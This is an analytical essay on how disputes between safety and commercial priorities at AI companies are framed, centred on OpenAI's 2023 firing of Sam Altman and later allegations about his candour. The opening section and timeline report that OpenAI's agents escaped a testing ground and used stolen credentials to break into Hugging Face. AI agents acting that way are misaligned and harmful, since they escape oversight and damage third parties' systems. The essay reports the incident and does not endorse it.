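# How conflicts between safety and commercial priorities inside AI companies are explained, and what each explanation implies for governance

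## What are these disputes about, and what does it mean to frame one?

OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) build large AI models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text and other data to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. The companies sell subscriptions to the public and charge other businesses according to use. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI Avoided a Costly Court Loss to Elon Musk* (2026) put OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion in May 2026, ahead of a possible stock market listing.

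The same companies warn that their product could do great damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 covered risks from cyberattacks, persuasion, models that act autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A further worry is superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities and that people might fail to control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%, as the podcast host Rob Wiblin notes in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. One of these worries took concrete form in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its agents, models that act on their own, had escaped from a testing ground and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, according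 to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

### Where safety and sales collide

Safety and commercial goals often align, since few customers want a model that misbehaves. They conflict most plainly over release dates, because tests and repairs take time, while a launch brings in customers and money at once. A source told Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic that after ChatGPT's success in late 2022, OpenAI could no longer present itself as an idealistic research lab because "there were customers looking to be served here and now". The Columbia Journalism Review also quotes the remark in *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023).

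Computing power is scarce too. Safety researchers need chips for their experiments, while other teams need them to train the next model and serve paying users. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, whose job was to find ways of controlling AI more capable than its makers. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and complained that the team had been "struggling for compute", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

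Staff are a third source of friction, because skilled people can leave. Transformer counted eight recent departures from OpenAI among people who had shown concern about safety, and Wiblin argues that companies respond to protest partly because they fear losing the talent they need. But pay gives staff a reason to stay. AI companies pay partly in equity (shares or rights to shares), which usually vests, or becomes the employee's own, only after a set period of employment. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about human extinction. According to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, he had worked there for four months and left two months before his first stock would have vested, but he kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

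These disputes are also about who has the authority to decide when a safety team objects to a sales plan. In most companies the chief executive decides. OpenAI's chief executive answered to the board of a nonprofit, which controlled the for-profit arm that Microsoft had invested in. An ordinary company's directors answer to shareholders, but a nonprofit has no owners, so its directors answer to a stated mission. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff then signed a letter demanding that the board resign, and Altman was back within five days.

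A public benefit corporation, by contrast, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Companies also publish safety frameworks, which are their own rules on the tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. A company that writes such a framework also applies it and can revise it, as OpenAI did in April 2025, so the framework does not by itself determine who makes the final decision.

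### The main disputes by date

- 2020–2021: A group of OpenAI staff leaves and founds Anthropic.
- 17–21 November 2023: OpenAI's board fires Altman, who returns as chief executive with a largely new board.
- Early 2024: Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns a rival, xAI, sues OpenAI over its departure from its nonprofit origins.
- April 2024: OpenAI fires Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.
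- May 2024: Sutskever and Leike resign, and OpenAI closes the Superalignment team.
- July 2024: OpenAI moves Aleksander Mądry, head of its Preparedness team, to other research.
- August–November 2024: John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, leaves for Anthropic, and the safety lead Lilian Weng leaves as well.
- April 2025: News breaks that Mądry's successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, has stepped down.
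- October 2025: OpenAI announces a new for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI Group, as a public benefit corporation.
- 18 May 2026: A jury finds that Musk sued too late, as Axios reported in *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026).
- July 2026: OpenAI discloses its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.
- August 2026: Google moves its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.
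- 9 September 2026: Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic, and senior colleagues who remain there endorse his warning, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.
- September 2026: Chief executives of leading AI companies call for a slowdown, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*.
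- Early October 2026: News breaks that David Robinson, a safety leader at OpenAI, has resigned and criticised its culture, according to Ecorazzi's *OpenAI Faces Internal Pressure as Safety Leader Resigns* (2026), which relays a Guardian report.
- 8–9 October 2026: Three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired the week before accuse it of putting corporate interests first; OpenAI replies that they mishandled sensitive information.
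- October 2026: Two researchers who resigned from Google DeepMind over military work reveal a lifetime ban on criticising the company, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.
- Autumn 2026: A draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had circulated privately leaks, and critics attack its limits on the power to halt a model.
- 3 November 2026: Google says that its contracts for new hires no longer forbid criticism after they leave.

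### What a frame is

People who agree on every date in this list can still disagree about what happened, partly because they frame the events differently. The communication scholar Robert Entman argued in *Framing* (1993) that writers frame an event when they pick out certain parts of it and give those parts more salience, meaning that readers are likelier to notice or remember them. Framing can promote up to four things: a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement on those involved, and a remedy.

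His example is the Cold War frame in American foreign news. It presented certain foreign events, such as civil wars, as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and recommended American support for the other side. One sentence can do several of these jobs, and a text need not do all four.

Entman illustrates the power of selection with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72%. When Kahneman and Tversky described identical programmes by the number of deaths, so that the certain option meant 400 people would die, only 22% chose it. But Entman cautions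 that a frame in a text may not sway readers, because they bring their own beliefs.

Frames also work by omission. Entman observes that before the Gulf War of 1991, American news carried a lively argument over whether to go to war soon or try sanctions first and probably go to war later, but almost nobody with access to the news argued for negotiation. People can therefore disagree fiercely within a single frame. Similarly, in an argument about whether to release a model in March or June, both sides take for granted that the company will build it and choose the date.

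The invented headline "Safety staff quit as Halden AI rushes chatbot to market" frames a dispute at an invented company. The problem is that a product may reach the public before it is ready, and the cause is commercial haste. The word "as" links the resignations to the launch but leaves open whether one led to the other. "Rushes" implies a moral judgement against the managers and in favour of those who left. The headline includes no remedy, but most readers will supply one, such as a delay or a veto for the safety staff. It omits how many people quit, what the tests found, what Halden's competitors were about to release, and whether earlier Halden products had already hurt anyone, any of which could change the diagnosis.

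Real headlines differed in a similar way on the day Altman was fired. An item dated 17 November 2023, listed beneath The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge*, gives "misleading" as the ground for the firing. That evening the same outlet published "OpenAI Leaders Split on AI ‘Safety’ Before Ousting Altman". Both could be accurate, but a board that has caught its chief executive in a deception needs a replacement, while a company split over safety needs a way to settle the disagreement, whoever runs it.

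### Five accounts and an objection

Five explanations recur across the disputes, and one objection applies to the way most of them set up the problem.

- The two-camp account holds that a safety-minded group and a commercially minded group inside a company fight for control, as in Hao and Warzel's description of a struggle between OpenAI's "two ideological extremes", which Goudarzi (2023) quotes in *A tale of two camps*.
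- The honesty account holds that the conflict is about whether a particular leader tells the truth to those meant to oversee him, and it starts from the OpenAI board's statement that Altman was "not consistently candid".
- The drift account holds that money, equity and the need for capital move a company toward profit whoever runs it.
- The race account holds that competition between companies or countries forces each to move faster than it would choose, so that, as Sharma and Monalisa argue in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, each can think itself responsible while the race as a whole is irresponsible.
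- The self-interest account holds that warnings about AI danger help the companies that issue them, through publicity or through regulatory capture, the shaping of rules by the very firms that the rules should restrain.
- The present-harms critique objects that the contrast of safety with profit leaves out people whom AI products already harm, a point that Stanusch and Rogers (2026) press in *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy* against talk of future superintelligence.

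These explanations can overlap. A race between companies may drive one of them toward profit, and a leader under that pressure may also mislead his board. But the explanations imply different remedies. Someone who blames a dishonest leader can hope to fix the company by replacing him, but if the race is to blame, his successor will probably behave in much the same way.

### Contest and substance

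Researchers who study election news distinguish reports about the game (who is ahead, who outwitted whom) from reports about the issues (what each candidate would do in office). The journalism professor Jay Rosen turned the distinction into the advice "not the odds, but the stakes". Andy Lee Roth applies the distinction to AI in Truthout's *Corporate Media Covers AI as a Contest of Elites*, a June 2026 opinion piece about the coverage of Musk's lawsuit. Drawing his examples from 104 articles in major American newspapers, Roth found Musk and Altman cast as "titans" in a "blockbuster" case, with much attention to their personalities, power struggles and even clothes in court. He argues that such coverage obscures the question of what AI will do to everyone else. The New Republic's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman Are on the Same Side* goes further and treats the feud as a minor episode in the story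 of AI companies forcing their plans on the public.

The contest that reporters described was part of the case itself. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told Musk's lawyers that the trial was not about the safety risks of AI. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reports that she also said the trial came down to whom the jurors would believe. The jury then decided the case on the basis of a deadline, which left the larger question about OpenAI's mission unanswered. An accurate account of those weeks in court would have included a good deal about personalities. The result of a contest can also matter, since the winners in November 2023 helped decide who sat on OpenAI's board.

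Contest coverage, which reports only who won, is easily confused with the two-camp account. The two-camp account makes a claim about causes, and a reporter can test it by asking what the factions disagreed about, how much computing power each received and which launch either side tried to delay.

### What researchers have counted

Nobody seems to have published a content analysis of news about disputes inside AI companies that codes a defined sample of articles by frame and reports how common each frame is. Roth's 104 articles come closest, but he uses them as a source of quotations to support an argument. Claims that the press presents these disputes mainly as safety against profit, or mainly as a clash of personalities, therefore rest on selected examples.

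The most detailed study of a single dispute covers social media posts about Altman's firing and return. Stanusch and Rogers collected about 1,900 posts from LinkedIn and 1,700 from X, then read a much smaller selection closely. On LinkedIn they found praise of Altman as a lone visionary, talk of a coming superintelligence, and a wish for regulation alongside doubt that governments could manage it. On X they also found demands for urgent state regulation and criticism of racism and of white men's dominance of the industry. Posts about AI's effects on the climate or on labour were too few to show up in the results. The study does not report how common each theme was, and its X sample leaned toward executives and managers at AI-related organisations, so its findings cannot be taken to represent newspaper coverage or public opinion.

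Research on news coverage looks at AI in general. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found significantly more mentions of government agencies and people in leadership positions after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It treats frames as groups of words that evoke a situation, such as leadership, so its frames do not show who gets the blame. GDELT Project's *Tracking Media Coverage Of OpenAI On TV News Over The Past Year* found that Altman's firing produced the year's largest burst of coverage of OpenAI or Altman on American cable television. This shows how much attention the dispute drew, but not how channels explained it.

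*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) found 687 uses of "safe" or "safety" and 386 of "risk" in OpenAI's public texts for 2024, while "ethics" appeared mostly in passing. Of 52 research articles that OpenAI had filed under "Ethics & Safety" by July 2025, seven used the word "ethics" in the body. Entman, following the sociologist William Gamson, points out that once a term is widely accepted, anyone who uses another risks losing credibility with the audience. "Safety" may have become such a term in these disputes, so critics concerned about discrimination or working conditions first have to argue that the word should cover them.

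## Was the 2023 firing of Sam Altman a fight between safety and profit?

On the morning of Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Three worked at the company: Altman, its chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. According to Quillette (2023), Sutskever and the outside directors fired Altman on a video call without Brockman.

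### The five days

OpenAI (2023) announced the decision the same day. After a review, the directors had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this made it harder for them to do their job. They gave no example and mentioned no disagreement over safety, though they restated OpenAI's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all humanity. OpenAI uses the term to mean AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as president. Fortune (2023) reported that he resigned within hours.

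Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over for the weekend while Altman talked to the board about returning. On Sunday night the directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as OpenAI's third chief executive in three days, according to Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023). Just before midnight Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman, Brockman and others leaving OpenAI would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team, according to VentureBeat (2023). Microsoft had invested more than $10 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on the nonprofit's board. It learned of the firing only minutes before Altman did, according to The Economist's *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (2023).

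Nadella's offer gave OpenAI's staff more leverage because they now had somewhere to go together. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reports that by mid-afternoon on Monday, more than 95% of them had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board reinstated Altman and Brockman. The signatories also claimed that the directors had told managers that the company's destruction would be "consistent with" its mission, according to CJR. Sutskever also signed, and wrote in a post that Goudarzi quotes, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions."

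Altman got his job back on Tuesday. Of the four directors who had fired him, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined D'Angelo on the board. Brockman also returned to his post, but he and Altman lost their board seats, and the new directors agreed to an investigation of the firing. Shear, who had helped negotiate Altman's return, was "deeply pleased" with the result, according to *Emmett Shear lasted just 72 hours as Sam Altman’s replacement* (Taylor, 2023).

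### How the two camps entered the story

The directors never explained what Altman had concealed, and journalists looked for a reason themselves. Hao and Warzel published the most influential explanation in The Atlantic on Sunday 19 November, while the outcome was still undecided. Drawing on interviews with ten current and former employees, they described one group as "born from Silicon Valley techno-optimism, energized by rapid commercialization" and the other as "steeped in fears that AI represents an existential risk to humanity" (quoted in Goudarzi). According to their article, the success of ChatGPT drove these groups apart until the leadership split as well. Altman had already referred to "tribes" at OpenAI in a 2019 email to staff, as CJR notes.

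Readers took up the explanation at once. On 20 November, Willison (2023), a software developer with a widely read blog, wrote that the article "strongly supports the theory" that the firing came from a disagreement between speed to market and caution. The commentators in The Week's *How OpenAI went from an altruistic nonprofit to typical Big Tech startup* gave differing explanations. James Ball saw a failed attempt to build a large technology company whose founder did not have unassailable power. Ben Thompson blamed OpenAI's structure and thought that, because of it, Microsoft was about to get the company's work for nothing.

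*The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split*, an article in The Economist, extended the split from one company to the whole of Silicon Valley. It described a conflict between "doomers", who fear that AI could destroy humanity, and "boomers", who play down that fear and want faster progress. The article linked the doomers to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Part of that movement now focuses on preventing an AI catastrophe. The article linked the boomers to effective accelerationism ("e/acc"), whose followers want to speed up AI development.

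Within a week of the firing, some accounts described it as a coup by effective altruists. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) said that three of the six directors had "deep ties" to the movement. *How Effective Altruism Split Silicon Valley* (McMillan and Seetharaman, 2023) also traced the crisis to the movement's influence. The Daily Beast went furthest, arguing that the events made sense only in light of an ideology that each of the four directors seemed to share. A month after the firing, Quillette placed the story of an effective altruist tribe among "the more lurid accounts of the affair".

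Two of the directors did have ties to effective altruism. McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, one of the movement's main institutions. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that supports the movement's causes and is funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The evidence for D'Angelo is weaker. Semafor reported that he had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook, sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company and voiced similar concerns about AI. He was also the only director who kept his seat. OpenAI had told a journalist in September that none of its directors were effective altruists, but The Daily Beast rejected that denial. Even if the denial was wrong, a director's past employers are weak evidence of why she voted as she did.

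The accelerationist half of the story fits the people involved even less well. In May, Altman had told Congress that the AI industry could "cause significant harm to the world" and asked for regulation. That same month he, Brockman and Sutskever published a call for governance of superintelligence, as Goudarzi notes, so the supposed leaders of both camps had signed the same warning six months before the firing. The Economist itself thought that Altman sympathised with both groups. It also found a commercial division beneath the philosophical one, in which the doomers tended to be early leaders with closed models and the boomers tended to be smaller firms trying to catch up with open ones. By that measure OpenAI belonged with the doomers, so Altman would have been leading a doomer company while fighting doomers on its board.

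### Signs that safety mattered

Even without the tribal version, the directors may simply have thought Altman was moving too fast. The best evidence comes from Sutskever, one of the directors. At an all-staff meeting after the firing, he suggested that it had been necessary "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity", according to Platformer. Some employees took him to mean that the company had been pushing the technology forward too fast. The New York Times reported that he had grown alarmed about the technology's dangers and thought Altman was paying them too little attention. Platformer adds that he was reportedly furious about a product Altman launched on 6 November, eleven days before the firing. The product let customers build their own chatbots, and safety researchers saw it as a step toward AI that acts on its own.

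Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe* (2023) cites a Bloomberg report in which an unnamed source said Altman and the board had disagreed about commercialisation, safety and the speed of development. It also cites a report by The Information that Sutskever had told staff Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's ability to supervise AI development.

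Sutskever's remarks can be read in more than one way. OpenAI's official mission is to build AGI for everyone's benefit, and a director could cite it to justify dismissing a chief executive over almost anything. Sutskever's remark about supervision is more informative, but it describes a board that could not do its work, which is close to the official statement about candour. A director might have cared about supervision because of the dangers of AI and still have voted to fire Altman because the director no longer believed him.

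The quarrel over an academic paper Toner co-wrote is similarly mixed. Altman thought the paper was too hard on OpenAI and too kind to Anthropic, and he reportedly confronted her about it. He then allegedly tried to remove her from the board. According to reports summarised by CJR, Toner and Sutskever used this attempt as evidence that Altman did not have OpenAI's best interests at heart. Directors had also argued for months over whom to appoint to vacant seats, according to a news summary listed in a bibliography by the writer Gwern.

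The paper was about safety, but the fight that followed was about votes on the board. Dismissing Altman required four of the six directors. If one of his allies had taken Toner's seat, Sutskever and the two remaining outside directors would have had only three votes. Directors had reason to resist that whether they worried about safety or simply wanted to be able to overrule their chief executive.

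Reuters reported, citing anonymous sources, that a research advance called Q* (pronounced "Q star") might have contributed to the firing, a theory that would have fit the two-camp account very well. The system could apparently do basic mathematics, which some observers saw as a step toward AGI. CJR reports that other sources soon disputed both the importance of the advance and its connection to Altman's removal.

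### Two people who ruled safety out

On Saturday 18 November, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, sent staff a memo, which Axios published in full in *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023). He wrote that the company could "say definitively" that the decision to fire Altman had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board".

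Lightcap spoke for the managers, whom the firing had taken by surprise. He had learned what he knew of the directors' reasons from conversations with them over the previous day, and he had an anxious staff and a large investor to calm. He wrote that OpenAI's safety *practices* were not the reason, which denies that the board had caught the company doing something unsafe but leaves open whether the directors feared where Altman was taking it. He also ruled out business practices, so anyone who cites the memo to rule out safety as a motive must rule out much of the commercial motive as well.

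Shear's statement is stronger evidence, because he had asked the directors for their reasons before he took the job. Shear (2023) wrote on X that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that their reasoning was "completely different from that". He added that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for "commercializing our awesome models".

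The phrase "completely different" is hard to square with a safety explanation, although the word "specific" leaves some room for one, since directors might lose confidence in a chief executive's general attitude to risk without disagreeing over any one product. Shear's position is a better reason to treat his statement with caution. He was trying to stop employees from leaving, and in the same message he promised to serve the company's customers well. He also had not investigated the firing. The first item of his plan for his first 30 days was to hire someone independent to do that, and he left the job long before the 30 days were up.

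He said much the same a month later, when he was no longer responsible for keeping the company together. In Mercury's *If AI were up to Emmett Shear* (2023), an interviewer asked him whether the dispute had been between AI factions. He answered that he saw no significant difference between Altman and the board on the dangers of AI or on how soon it would reach human level. He said he could not see into anyone's mind but had "no evidence" of a factional dispute. Shear was also unlikely to be speaking for a commercial camp, since he had consulted for Anthropic and Axios described him at his appointment as a vocal supporter of a slowdown in advanced AI.

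That last fact offers some support to both sides. The directors are unlikely to have promised Shear their support for selling OpenAI's models if they wanted to stop the sales. But they might have found a less outspoken candidate if they were indifferent to the speed of AI.

### Changed sides and employee shares

Sutskever's decision to sign the employees' letter on Monday is better evidence of the consequences he feared by then than of his motives for removing Altman on Friday. Some observers thought it ruled out the safety explanation, and AIPressRoom's *The Mystery at the Heart of the OpenAI Chaos* treats it as an apparent sign that he and the board had not acted out of fear about how Altman was handling the technology. But in his post Sutskever regretted the harm to OpenAI and promised to do everything he could to "reunite the company". He did not say that his worries had been mistaken.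 He could have voted to remove Altman for the sake of safety and then, on finding that nearly everyone was about to leave for Microsoft, decided that the removal would do more harm than keeping him. Memos that Sutskever had written about Altman's alleged deceptions came to light later and are relevant mainly to the honesty account.

The other signatures are hard to interpret for a different reason. Before the firing, OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell up to $1 billion of their stock in a deal that would have valued the company at $86 billion. The departures threw the sale into doubt, according to Today in the Markets, which carried a Financial Times report. The outside directors held no equity. Employees were not asked why they signed the letter, and they could have been protecting their savings, showing loyalty to a popular leader, or protesting a decision that nobody had explained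 to them.

Still, the number of signatures is hard to reconcile with a staff split into two camps of similar size. If more than 95% demanded Altman's return, then either the safety camp was very small or most of its members signed too. SiliconANGLE (2023) relayed a report that three senior researchers left on the day of the firing, including Mądry, who led the team that assessed the dangers of OpenAI's models. The article does not give his reasons, but his departure that day would be surprising if a safety faction had just taken control of the company.

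### Four groups instead of two

Shear thinks that talking about two camps misdescribes the wider argument about AI. In an interview with Segan, *Emmett Shear on AI’s culture wars*, he instead divides people into four groups, based on how large they expect AI's effects to be and, separately, whether they want to speed the technology up or slow it down.

| | AI's effects will be moderate | AI will transform the world |
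|---|---|---|
| **Speed up** | Techno-optimists, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, who expect a useful technology like earlier ones | The original effective accelerationists, who would accept it if machines replaced humanity |
| **Pause or regulate** | Critics of large technology companies, who would regulate AI for the reasons they would regulate Facebook | Effective altruists and others who fear that AI could kill everyone |

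Camps that agree on one question can disagree on nearly everything else. Andreessen and the original accelerationists both want AI developed faster, but he does not expect it to end humanity, while they think it might and do not mind. Shear regards the accelerationists and the effective altruists as "mostly the same people". Both groups foresee machines that improve themselves beyond human control, and they disagree only about whether human extinction would be bad. Techno-optimists often call themselves accelerationists, but their picture of AI is closer to that of the left-wing critics who want to regulate it. Shear complained that investors who merely liked technology had adopted the label "e/acc", so that it no longer indicated what its users believed. He thought "effective altruism" had become similarly loose, since it covers people who buy malaria nets as well as people who study extinction.

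The table also leaves some questions open. Shear counted himself among those who fear extinction, yet he told Mercury that he was "not that into slowing down right now". He wanted a pause when AI came close to human level, and he estimated that general AI was four to 40 years away. A board whose members agreed about the danger could therefore still split over when to slow down.

If Shear was right about their beliefs, Altman and the directors who fired him all belong on the right-hand side of the table. Their disagreement would then have been about something narrower than worldviews, perhaps how quickly to release products, who could overrule the chief executive, or whether he was telling the board what it needed to know. Dividing them into two camps obscures such practical disputes.

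It also leaves out Altman's other businesses. While running OpenAI, he was launching a cryptocurrency project, raising a venture fund and seeking billions of dollars for a company to make AI chips. Platformer saw an obvious conflict between a nonprofit meant to develop AI cautiously and a chief executive whose chip company might speed up that development, and asked what Altman had told the board about these ventures. A director could object to them over safety, conflicts of interest, or both.

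The safety-versus-profit account also leaves out the critics in the lower left of the table, even though they too want stricter rules. Present-harms critics object to this omission. Semafor observed that the AI safety field had developed separately from the civil society groups that already worked on racial and gender bias and on privacy.

### What survives of the two-camp account

The day after Altman's return, Hao defended the account in a conversation with Hendrix, *The Saga at OpenAI* (2023), by pointing to OpenAI's history. When the nonprofit created a for-profit arm to raise money, some people joined to build products, while others joined because they believed the nonprofit could halt the commercial side if it had to. ChatGPT then reached 100 million users, which the first group took as proof of how much the technology could earn. The second group saw people using it in unexpected and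 sometimes abusive ways, and took this as proof that their fears were justified.

In the same conversation, Hendrix asked whether anyone yet knew why the board had fired Altman. Hao said there was "absolutely no idea", and she did not know whether Sutskever had started the revolt or only delivered its message. This answer is consistent with her account of the camps if that account describes conditions at OpenAI before the firing rather than the reason for the vote. But many of those who repeated her account treated the division between the camps as the reason.

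Hao kept to the explanation in her later book, *Empire of AI*, which Big Think summarises as saying that an ideological rift split the leadership in two. But the book describes the two sides differently. One side thought that only a for-profit company could raise enough money to build AGI, and the other feared that private investment would get in the way of the mission. This dispute is more about capital than extinction, which brings the two-camp account close to the drift account.

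Other defenders argue from the outcome. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* concluded that OpenAI, though still a nonprofit, had proved "entirely beholden to ruthless capitalism". CJR judged that those in favour of acceleration appeared to have won. Toner and Sutskever did lose their board seats, and the new directors had backgrounds in business. But the outcome cannot show why the directors fired Altman, because investors and staff would have had the same reasons to fight a firing over dishonesty. The victory was also incomplete, since Altman lost his own seat and faced an investigation.

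The most persuasive defence of the safety explanation starts from the board's own statement, which complained about Altman's candour. The directors answered to a mission they could not protect if the chief executive kept things from them, so a complaint about candour could also be a complaint about safety. Later reporting supports this to some extent. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes a board that came to distrust Altman, and recounts what he told the directors about safety review in 2022. If he misled them about that, it makes little sense to treat honesty and safety as competing explanations.

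The two-camp account is right that OpenAI contained people with different priorities, and several reports connect those differences with friction between Altman and the board. The evidence is weaker for the version in which the directors fired him to slow AI down. Two executives who had spoken to the directors denied that safety was the reason, and the reports that point to safety rely largely on unnamed sources and on remarks by Sutskever that fit more than one motive. The journalist Ronan Farrow said in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that even after years of good reporting there had been no definitive understanding of the specific allegations, and that a law firm's review had not provided one.

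Those who blame a struggle between camps usually want to give the cautious side more authority. In November 2023 the directors, if they were such a side, already had the authority to dismiss the chief executive, and they used it. But they lacked the support of the staff and of Microsoft, and without it they would soon have had little left to govern. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had funded both effective altruist groups and AI companies, told Semafor that the crisis showed the "fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world should not rely on them.

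## Is the problem the honesty of particular leaders?

A company's directors see little of its work firsthand. They meet occasionally, read what managers prepare and ask questions, and the chief executive shapes most of the answers. If a board rules that no model may go on sale until a safety team has tested it, and the chief executive falsely says the tests are finished, even cautious directors have no reason to step in. On the honesty account, then, a board needs to be able to believe its chief executive before the two can usefully debate how fast to release models.

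Helen Toner, one of the four directors who fired Altman in November 2023, made this case six months later on The TED AI Show podcast. Fortune (2024) quotes her as saying that Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at OpenAI and in some cases resorted to "outright lying to the board". In video testimony for Musk's lawsuit two years later, she said the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause". According to CBS News, the pattern concerned Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight.

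### Toner's examples

Toner gave four examples on the podcast. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, a blog post written soon afterwards, compares each with the public evidence.

In the best-known example, Toner said the directors learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released in November 2022. Altman did not deny this but replied that OpenAI had expected a low-key research release, that the underlying model had been available for about eight months, and that he had discussed release plans with the board. The post accepts Toner's claim but doubts that this was misconduct, because nobody has produced a rule requiring Altman to tell the directors. That seems fair to him, although a board that let its chief executive decide which launches it heard about was already in a weak position.

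Toner's next example was the OpenAI Startup Fund, an investment fund. She said Altman never told the board that he owned it, while constantly claiming to have no financial interest in the company. OpenAI said that putting the fund in his name had been the quickest way to start, that he had no personal investment in it, and that the arrangement was always temporary. Altman's ownership ended by April 2024. The post found no public statement in which he denied every financial interest. He had told a Senate hearing, "I have no equity in OpenAI", which was literally true. He may have made a broader denial to the directors in private, but Toner has not published one.

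Another example is the attempt to remove Toner herself. People with knowledge of the conversations told The New York Times that Altman had called other directors and said that Tasha McCauley wanted Toner off the board. When they asked McCauley, she called this "absolutely false". The Wall Street Journal's sources said, more mildly, that Altman had left one director with a misleading impression of another's view. In 2024 only Toner had made the accusation under her own name, and the anonymous sources could have been as few as two, possibly including Toner and McCauley.

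Only one of Toner's four examples is directly about safety. She said that Altman had "on multiple occasions" given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not know how well those processes worked. If true, this is the most serious of the four, but it is also the least detailed, as she named no product, date or document.

Altman said that he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection. Toner had already said that he could give an innocent-sounding explanation for any single case, and that the four directors stopped believing him because the cases kept coming. Many small incidents can add up to strong evidence, but an outsider who has seen only four incidents, two of them with plausible explanations, cannot judge whether the full set does.

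### The memos and the notes

The New Yorker reported many more incidents in April 2026, in a 16,000-word investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Farrow worked on it for a year and a half, according to his thread, which IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reproduces. The two reporters interviewed more than 100 people and obtained internal memos and over 200 pages of other documents.

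Ilya Sutskever compiled the memos, about seventy pages in total, in autumn 2023, before Altman's firing. Tech Brew reports that one begins with a list headed "Sam exhibits a consistent pattern of . . .", and that the first item is "Lying". The other documents include the private notes of Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. He wrote, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." Farrow and Marantz describe the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

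Amodei's notes describe the negotiations over Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI. His chief safety demand was to protect a promise in OpenAI's charter that if another company came closer to building AGI safely, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. As the deal closed, he found that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any merger with such a company. The veto weakened the safeguard, but his late discovery of it does not by itself prove that Altman had lied.

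In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow said that Altman called Amodei and his sister, who also worked at OpenAI, into a room and accused them of working against him. Altman named another executive as his source. That executive came in and denied telling him this, and Altman then denied having said it himself, according to someone who was there.

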